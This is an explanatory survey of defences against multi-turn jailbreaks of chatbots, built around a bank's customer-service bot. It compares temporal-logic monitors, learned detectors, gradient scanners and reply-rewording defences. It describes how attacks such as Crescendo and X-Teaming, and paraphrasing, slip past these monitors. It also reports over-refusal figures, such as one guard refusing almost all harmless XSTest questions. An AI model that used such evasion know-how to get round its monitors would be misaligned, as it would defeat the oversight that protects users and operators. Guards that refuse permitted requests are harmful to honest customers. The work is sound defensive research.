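The ranking by F1 also changes. At its English rates, WildGuard would catch 49 attacks and raise 89 false alarms, so 35% of its alarms would be for real attacks. Its F1 would be 0.41, and SpecGuard's would fall from 0.942 to 0.15. A bank that blocks replies automatically might prefer WildGuard, even though it misses half of the attacks.

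SpecGuard looks more useful for reviewing stored conversations. Staff would read 1,156 flagged conversations instead of 10,000 and would still see almost all of the attacks, with the relevant turns marked. A bank's true rates could be better or worse, because its customers rarely discuss anything like the harmful subjects in the benchmarks but do write about theft and fraud.

### What the proof covers

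Li, Chen and colleagues prove that each automaton reaches Violation exactly when its formula is true of the sequence of facts. The proof is sound but covers the easy part, because the automata have only two or three states. It does not cover the 52 matchers that turn the text into facts. If the matchers miss a harmful objective, the automaton will not reach Violation, even though it is working correctly.

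The paper acknowledges this limit and says that it evaluates missing and spurious facts separately, but neither the main text nor the appendices give an accuracy figure for the matchers. Their errors count in the overall results, so the matchers clearly work well on these benchmarks. The integrity checks add no evidence about the matchers' accuracy. In one check, all 1,652 alarm records from randomly generated facts reproduced the alarm, but the test involved no conversations.

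The researchers say they defend against an adaptive attacker, but this is also untested. Their test conversations are all fixed recordings, and the paper contains no test in which someone rewords messages to avoid the matchers. It does warn that facts tied to surface wording become unstable when messages are paraphrased, and that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them.

Paraphrasing can evade any detector that depends on listed words and phrases. A bank's matcher for investment questions might recognise "Which shares should I buy?" but miss "Whose business would you back?" The matchers might produce hardly any facts from a conversation in Spanish. An adaptive attacker can try many wordings to find one that works, while the matchers stay the same until someone edits them.

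The fact for an effective refusal is the weakest point, because all ten patterns require it to be absent. If the matchers wrongly detect a refusal in a reply, no pattern can be completed in that turn. This could happen when a reply declines to give investment advice and then gives some anyway. SpecGuard has matchers for substantive content next to stock refusal phrases, but the paper doesn't report how often they classify these mixed replies correctly.

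The researchers also claim that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had defined multi-turn violations as explicit, machine-checkable temporal rules. This may be true for a full set of jailbreak patterns, but the broader idea isn't new. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system by Cohen and colleagues that enforces temporal rules on conversations. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, had also used temporal logic to monitor language models, with business rules as their examples.

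### Enforcing the bank's order of steps

SpecGuard checks for harmful content, so it would not detect a chatbot giving out an account balance before verifying the user's identity. To enforce a dialogue-flow constraint like this, a developer would have to change the facts SpecGuard uses, its formulas and when it runs its check.

The facts for the identity rule should come from the application's log, so that no matcher has to interpret the customer's words. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks on agents and found that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

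The record also needs a separate entry for each event, because SpecGuard puts everything in a turn into one unordered set. When a customer sends the right security answers, the bank's bot runs the check and gives the balance within the same turn. The set {check passed, balance given} would be the same if the bot had given the balance before running the check.

F and X cannot express "never before" unless a stored fact tells the monitor what has already happened. Temporal logic has another operator for this, U, meaning "until". Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a shop that must not ship a product until it has confirmed payment. For the bank, a first attempt would be:

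¬balance given U check passed

This is too strict, because p U q also requires q to happen at some point. A customer who asks about opening hours and leaves would break the rule without having seen a balance. The developer has to allow for conversations in which the bot never gives one, using G for "always":

(¬balance given U check passed) ∨ G ¬balance given

There is still a gap. Once a customer passes the check, the formula is satisfied for the rest of the chat, even if they then enter someone else's account number. The rule has to start again with each new account:

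G(new account → ((¬balance given U check passed) ∨ G ¬balance given))

Here → means "if … then". An automaton would enforce either of the last two formulas exactly as written, including the one with the gap, so the developer has to find such mistakes by trying the rule on example conversations.

For actions, the monitor also has to run before the call. Holding back a reply can keep a balance from the customer, but it cannot undo a payment or cancel a replacement card that the bot has already ordered. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar by restricting what the model can generate. It reports that its agents followed the rules in 100% of cases and completed at least as many tasks as agents with existing guardrails. Much of that score follows from the design, as with the checker in *LEANGUARD*.

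To protect only the balance, the bank doesn't need temporal rules, because checking `$verified` inside `get_balance` is enough. Temporal rules are more useful when a requirement involves several functions, or when an auditor wants to check old logs without relying on the code that produced them.

Rules about what the bot says still need something to interpret the text. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label the events and formulas to check their order. On rules about sequences of events, small models used this way detected violations as well as or better than much larger models that judged the whole record. The larger models became less accurate as the gaps between events and the number of rules grew. A bank could therefore have a small model label each reply as investment advice or not. This would handle paraphrases better than a word list, although an attacker could try to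 mislead that model too.

Some requirements cannot be judged while the chat is still going on. For example, if the bank must send a notice after a customer disputes a payment, a notice that has not been sent yet may still come later. *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives monitors three verdicts for such cases: true, false and inconclusive. The dispute rule would stay inconclusive until the chat ended, when it would be too late to send the notice in the conversation. The bank would do better to require the notice in the same reply or the next one, which SpecGuard's two operators can express.

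## Detecting attacks across turns and altering the reply

SpecGuard's matchers can miss an attack whose wording isn't on their lists. Detectors built on language models should handle paraphrases better, but their designers still have to decide what to keep from earlier turns. A detector that keeps too little can't interpret a message such as "Tell me more about the third one," and one that keeps everything can miss a single suspicious message among twenty ordinary ones.

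*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps much of the conversation in compressed form.

| Detector | What it uses from earlier turns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | An encoding of each of the last 24 messages | Training on about 99,000 conversations |
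| THRD | The full text, two verdicts on the previous turn and recent risk scores | Up to three extra model calls per turn |
| Defensive M2S | A list of the user's messages, without the replies | Training on 779 conversations |
| Gradient scanner | The user's last few messages | Access to the protected model's weights |

### Encoding each message separately

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, a security company, built a detector that estimates the probability that a conversation is a jailbreak. It works in two stages. First, a small language model converts each user or bot message into numbers that summarise the whole message and encode each token (a word or part of a word) in more detail. The model encodes each message separately, so this stage does not capture connections between messages.

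A second, smaller network compares the summaries, taking into account their order and who wrote them, so it can detect when the conversation returns to a subject the bot has already refused. It can also use the encodings of individual tokens when a summary is too coarse. The detector does not use the bot's final reply, so a company can run it before the bot answers.

Encoding the messages separately saves a lot of computation. A standard model compares every token with every other, so 24 messages of 256 tokens joined into one text need 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. Separate encoding needs 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds relatively few. A live service could also store the encodings and encode only the newest message at each turn.

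The detector cuts each message to 256 tokens and keeps only the last 24 messages (12 turns). If a customer sets up a pretext in the first three turns and uses it in the sixteenth, the detector no longer has those early messages.

### What the detector was tested on

The test set had 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with general models from Meta and Anthropic, and with a simpler version of the detector that averages the message summaries and so ignores how the messages relate.

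| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, three separate analyses | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Averaged summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Llama ran three analyses, covering the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns, and any one of them could flag the conversation.

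The detector's F1 was 0.94. Hu and colleagues report 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the model's published precision and recall give 0.84, so the detector's lead is larger than they claim. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The averaged version shows how much of that lead comes from training data. It cannot relate one message to another, but it was trained on the same 98,626 conversations as the full detector, and those conversations included many of the kinds of attack in the test. Its recall was close to that of Opus 4.7, and it had fewer false positives. The full detector, which does relate messages to one another, had recall 16.5 points higher than the averaged version.

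Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared opening or closing messages with the training set. But they generated about 55% of the test attacks themselves, using strategies that also appear in the training data, so their description of the test as "out-of-distribution" is too strong. The detector gave late user messages up to 16 times as much weight in attacks as in safe conversations. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the detector learned to recognise escalation. But many of the synthetic attacks place the harmful message near the end, so the detector may have learned the message's usual position instead.

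The legitimate conversations included 2,800 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and others the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. About 18% of all the legitimate conversations were on sensitive subjects or looked like attacks in structure. Hu and colleagues don't give a separate false-positive rate for this group. If all the false alarms came from it, its rate would be about 16%, which matters to a bank whose customers write about fraud. Even at the overall rate of 2.8%, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real if attacks made up 1% of conversations, as in the calculation for SpecGuard.

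All the test conversations were recorded. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who adapts to the replies, but they leave robustness against adaptive attacks to future work.

### Adding history to a risk score

Ma and colleagues' THRD needs no training. It prompts a language model to make three judgements:

- How risky is the newest message, from 1 to 5?
- Is the conversation as a whole heading towards harm?
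- Could the bot's reply help the user cause harm?

THRD makes the third judgement only in some turns, such as when the message is moderately risky, and only after the bot has sent its reply. Ordinary code then combines the results. Let R be the newest message's risk. Let H equal a fixed number γ if the model judged the conversation unsafe in the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. Let B equal γ if the bot's last reply might help cause harm, and 0 otherwise. The risk score is

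F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βB²),

where α and β are weights. The middle term falls from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5, so history counts most when the newest message looks harmless. If F hasn't fallen over three turns, THRD adds a penalty, δ. The bot answers normally up to a score of 2, answers under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything for the rest of the conversation.

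Here is a conversation with invented settings of α = β = 0.5, γ = 2 and δ = 0.5.

| Turn | R | Verdicts from the previous turn | F | F with penalty | Bot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None yet | 2.0 | 2.0 | Normal answer |
| 2 | 2 | Both unsafe | 3.5 | 3.5 | Constrained answer |
| 3 | 2 | Both unsafe | 3.5 | 4.0 | Refusal from now on |

No message scores more than 2, but the third triggers a refusal. The rule also treats a constant score as a rising one. With the same settings, an honest customer who sends three messages that each score 2, with no unsafe verdicts, reaches 2.5 and starts getting constrained answers.

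### THRD's results and their cost

Ma and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded instead of the detector's recall. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with HarmBench requests used for the attacks.

| Defence | X-Teaming succeeds | Tempest succeeds | XSTest questions refused |
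|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| PROACT at each turn | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| SAGE at each turn | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

When THRD defended Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time and Tempest attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time. The model refused 12.4% of the XSTest questions with THRD, compared with 9.6% without a defence.

Removing both the history and reply checks raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 33.3%. But XSTest contains only single questions, so the false-positive rate for whole conversations is unknown. This gap is serious because a single false alarm ends the conversation.

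This permanent refusal contributes less than the other parts. Turning it off raised X-Teaming's success rate to only 5.2%. A bank could reasonably accept that increase and let customers continue, or transfer them to a member of staff.

THRD is also slow. Its checks take about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama on one consumer graphics card, and the history check takes most of that time. A bank could use faster hardware, but the check would still have to process a longer text at every turn.

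Finally, the verdict on a reply takes effect only from the next turn. This may be enough to stop an attack that builds up slowly, but it can't stop the bot from disclosing an account balance in a single reply.

### Does the order of turns matter?

Ma and colleagues shuffled the conversation history before the check received it, which raised Tempest's success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. These differences are tiny for a test of only 100 requests. The content of users' earlier messages seems to have mattered much more than their order.

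Researchers disagree about how much multi-turn attacks depend on their structure. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites a finding that these attacks are roughly equivalent to repeated single-message attacks. In that work, the success rate after k attempts follows S(k) = A − B × e^(−ck), which rises quickly and then levels off at A. If this is right, a detector should mainly look for persistence, and counting suspicious attempts might be nearly as good as analysing how they connect.

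In controlled experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that an attack's effectiveness depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised their intent across turns than on matched increases in text length or the number of queries. The gain that Hu and colleagues got from relating messages to one another is also easier to explain if this structure matters. A bank can count attempts with little effort, so doing so is worthwhile whether or not structure matters more.

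### Raising the alarm earlier

Yan and colleagues' SafeDream aims to detect an attack before the model complies. It accumulates evidence with CUSUM, a statistical method that keeps a running total of scores. CUSUM usually subtracts an allowance from each score before adding it, and never lets the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.1, twenty ordinary messages that score 0.06 leave the total at zero, while six that score 0.2 raise it to 0.6. This avoids flagging customers just for having long conversations. In ambiguous cases, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue if it were an attack and if it were harmless. Yan and colleagues measure its "detection lead", which is how long before the model complies SafeDream raises the alarm.

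According to Li, Chen and colleagues, TurnGate locates the earliest turn at which the conversation as a whole provides enough information to do harm. This suits attacks that split a harmful request across turns, because the last piece of information may look no worse than the first.

### Keeping only the user's messages

*Defensive M2S* reduces the computation needed to check long conversations by discarding the bot's replies. It puts the user's messages into a single list and trains a guard model to classify the list. When the list is formatted with bullet points, the average SafeDialBench conversation shrinks from 3,231 tokens to 173, a reduction of about 95%.

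Training on lists also takes fewer tokens. For the 779 training conversations, the paper counts 169,000 tokens with lists and 15.7 million with full conversations, a 93-fold reduction. However, the larger figure includes generating all of the bot's replies and then training on every partial version of each conversation. With 10 turns and 100 tokens per message, that method uses 21,000 tokens, while the list uses 1,000. Training once on a finished conversation whose replies already exist would use 2,000, so most of the reduction in this example comes from the choice of comparison.

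The effect on recall varied greatly with the guard model and the format of the list. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bullet points | Numbered list | Python-like code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

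Qwen3Guard's headline result of 93.8% fell to 33.6% when the bullet points were replaced with numbers, although the messages were the same. A detector that depends so heavily on list formatting has probably not learned a reliable way to recognise attacks. Nemotron's recall with bullet points ranged from 43% to 90% across the three runs, so the same set-up can produce very different detectors.

SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so a guard model that flagged everything would score 100%. The paper measured false positives only for Llama Guard, not for the Qwen3Guard configuration that did best. Llama Guard wrongly flagged one or two of the 93 harmless conversations in a smaller test set and caught 98% of the attacks in that set, a much higher share than on SafeDialBench.

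Discarding the replies also removes evidence. If the bank's bot has just named three funds, the list doesn't show that a question about "the last one" concerns them. It also doesn't show whether the bot refused the previous request or began to help, which could distinguish a confused customer from an attack that is working.

### When history hides the attack

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* adapted GradSafe, a detector for single messages, to conversations. A gradient is the direction in which a model's weights would change to make a given output more likely. GradSafe calculates the gradient for answering a message with "Sure" and measures how closely it matches the gradients that known harmful requests produce. The study scored windows of one or more user messages this way and took the highest score in the conversation.

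They first tested a three-message window on the 537 human-written MHJ attacks and 183 harmless conversations generated by a language model. The AUC was 0.98, but it fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real WildChat conversations replaced the generated ones. The threshold chosen on the generated conversations wrongly flagged 9% of them, but it flagged 91% of the real ones.

Part of the drop comes from the generated set, which was mostly polished two-turn chats about topics such as cooking and travel, whereas the researchers had matched the real conversations to the attacks in length. They also left some jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Neither point justifies using a threshold that would stop nine customers in ten.

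Here are the AUCs against the real conversations. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attacks and protected model | One message | Three messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, longer windows made detection worse. The researchers attribute this to dilution, since each ordinary message in the window moves the gradient away from the harmful reference. Gibbs and colleagues also found that checks performed worse with conversation history, though their checks were prompted GPT-3.5 models. The averaged version of Hu and colleagues' detector may have a similar weakness, because one harmful message contributes little to an average over twenty messages.

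The Crescendo result is more worrying, because with longer windows the detector ranked successful attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. The researchers found that Crescendo's messages were formal and neutral, while real users' messages could be emotional or touch on sensitive subjects. The harmful content usually appeared in the bot's replies, which the detector never received. Crescendo was not designed to evade this detector, so an attack that was might be even harder to catch.

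On Qwen the detector barely worked, and using all the messages was slightly better than using one, so dilution doesn't explain every case. The researchers tried three fixes, including subtracting the effect of the earlier messages, but none beat the basic three-message version.

Detectors that use history may still work despite these failures. Hu and colleagues' detector avoids several of these problems because it keeps messages separate, includes most of the replies and was trained on real chats. A bank should still set any detector's threshold using its own customers' conversations, because WildChat users probably write about different things.

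### Misleading an automated attacker

Automated attacks usually need a judge to tell them whether they are making progress. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, exploit this by rewording the bot's replies so that the attacker's judge gives misleading scores. The defence works in four steps:

1. The bot's model writes a reply as usual.
2. A second, smaller model rewords the reply so that it seems more harmful but means the same.
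3. A third model checks that each version implies the other. If it doesn't, the second model tries again, up to five times.
4. The user receives the reworded reply.

An automated attacker may then stop because its judge has classified the attack as successful, even though the bot gave nothing useful, or it may base its next message on a reply that only seemed promising.

Gong and colleagues trained the rewording model on pairs of replies with the same meaning, one of which Llama Guard had rated more likely to be unsafe. They tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with 159 HarmBench requests. The table compares attack success rates against D-Judge with those against Qwen3Guard, which checks each turn separately, and NBF, which tracks risk across turns.

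| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | NBF | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 75.5% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 64.2% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 28.9% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 64.8% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 50.2% | 8.6% |

NBF did worse than Qwen3Guard in this test, even though it tracks the conversation. Tracking the conversation evidently doesn't make up for judging each turn less well.

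The 8.6% average depends partly on attackers stopping early. Gong and colleagues assess the bot's original reply when the attack ends, so an attack that stops too soon counts as a failure. When they made X-Teaming continue after its judge had rated the attack a success, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. The results also depend on which model the attacker uses as the judge. In a separate X-Teaming test with a four-point scale, D-Judge reduced the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

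Telling the judge that replies might have been reworded made little difference, and X-Teaming still succeeded only 17.0% of the time. D-Judge therefore has some resistance to an attacker who knows about it, though the attacker could try other ways of scoring replies.

### What rewording means for honest users

D-Judge rewords replies to all users. On MT-Bench, a general test in which a model grades the answers, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. The writing score fell most, from 9.65 to 8.25. Gong and colleagues point out that wording designed to mislead judges may also have affected the grader's scores. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows instructions, scores hardly changed.

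Neither test measured whether customers dislike the new wording. If the bank applied the same idea to its ban on investment advice, its refusals would sound more like advice. An honest customer might act on one, and a regulator might object. Gong and colleagues also tried making replies seem less harmful, which would be safer for the bank, but the X-Teaming attack then succeeded 34.8% of the time. Either way, the bank should exempt its fixed texts, as with CALM's rewording component.

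Rewording takes about 5.4 milliseconds per token, and an ordinary reply needs 1.5 attempts on average. A 200-token reply would therefore take about 1.6 seconds longer, not counting the check on its meaning.

The main objection to D-Judge is that a person doesn't need a judge model, because they can read the reply and see whether it contains what they wanted, such as a fund recommendation. D-Judge preserves the reply's meaning, so if the bot recommends a fund, the customer still gets the recommendation. The tests used only automated attacks, so they give no reason to expect the same protection against people like the MHJ testers.

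Even automated attackers don't always need a judge model. If the aim is to obtain a balance before the identity check, a short program can look for an amount of money in the reply. D-Judge is also unlikely to work against prompts that an attacker has already perfected on a different model, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore best used to slow down automated searches for harmful content, alongside checks that block harmful replies.

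### Asking questions to confirm intent

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, also change the reply, but they try to make the user reveal more. They use a follow-up question as a honeypot, which in computer security is a decoy that attracts intruders so that defenders can study them.

The system first assigns the user's message to one of 13 sensitive subjects and estimates how close the user is to a harmful goal. A fine-tuned Llama-3 8B model then writes a question that seems to invite more detail without providing any usable instructions. A filter removes dangerous detail from the main reply, and the user receives the filtered reply along with the question. If the user responds more explicitly, a judge model has better evidence of intent than the first message provided.

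Wu and colleagues tested the honeypot with MHJ data and ActorAttack. They report that it defended successfully in 98.05% of cases, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. They don't explain how they combined an automated attack with a dataset of finished human conversations, and they call their paper "a very simple preprint" that lacks large-scale measurements.

Their intended measure is the share of all requests handled correctly, counting both attacks blocked and legitimate requests allowed. But MHJ contains no legitimate requests, as they acknowledge, so a system that blocked every request would have scored 100% in this test. Their claim that the honeypot preserves the experience of honest users is therefore untested.

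A bait question could also trap honest customers. Suppose someone asks the bank's bot how people their age usually save, and it replies, "Are you wondering which fund would suit you?" Many customers would say yes out of interest in funds, without knowing that the bank forbids such advice or intending to break a rule. A neutral question, such as "Would you like to know about our savings accounts?", would help the customer with less risk of misunderstanding.

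The honeypot doesn't depend on an automated judge in the way D-Judge does, so it could in principle work against human attackers. But a person can ignore the question, give an innocent answer or become suspicious. ActorAttack builds its messages from the bot's replies, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often a human attacker would be caught by the question.

### History in OpenAI's Guardrails library

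Commercial guardrail libraries have begun to check conversation history as standard. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check in the company's Guardrails library that uses a language model to look for attempts to get round safety rules. The check analyses the conversation history for gradual escalation and returns a verdict with a confidence score, so developers can get a basic multi-turn check without building a separate system.

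The check looks for manipulation, such as role-play or social engineering, not harmful content in general. A customer's polite request for a balance before the identity check may contain neither, so the bank would still need the condition inside `get_balance`.

In the library's quickstart guide, OpenAI tells developers to add messages to the history only after they pass the guardrails. This presumably stops a blocked message from influencing later replies, but it also leaves a check that reads only this history, like SpecGuard, with no record of failed attempts. The bank can log blocked messages separately, so that the bot's model never receives them but staff can see that someone keeps trying.
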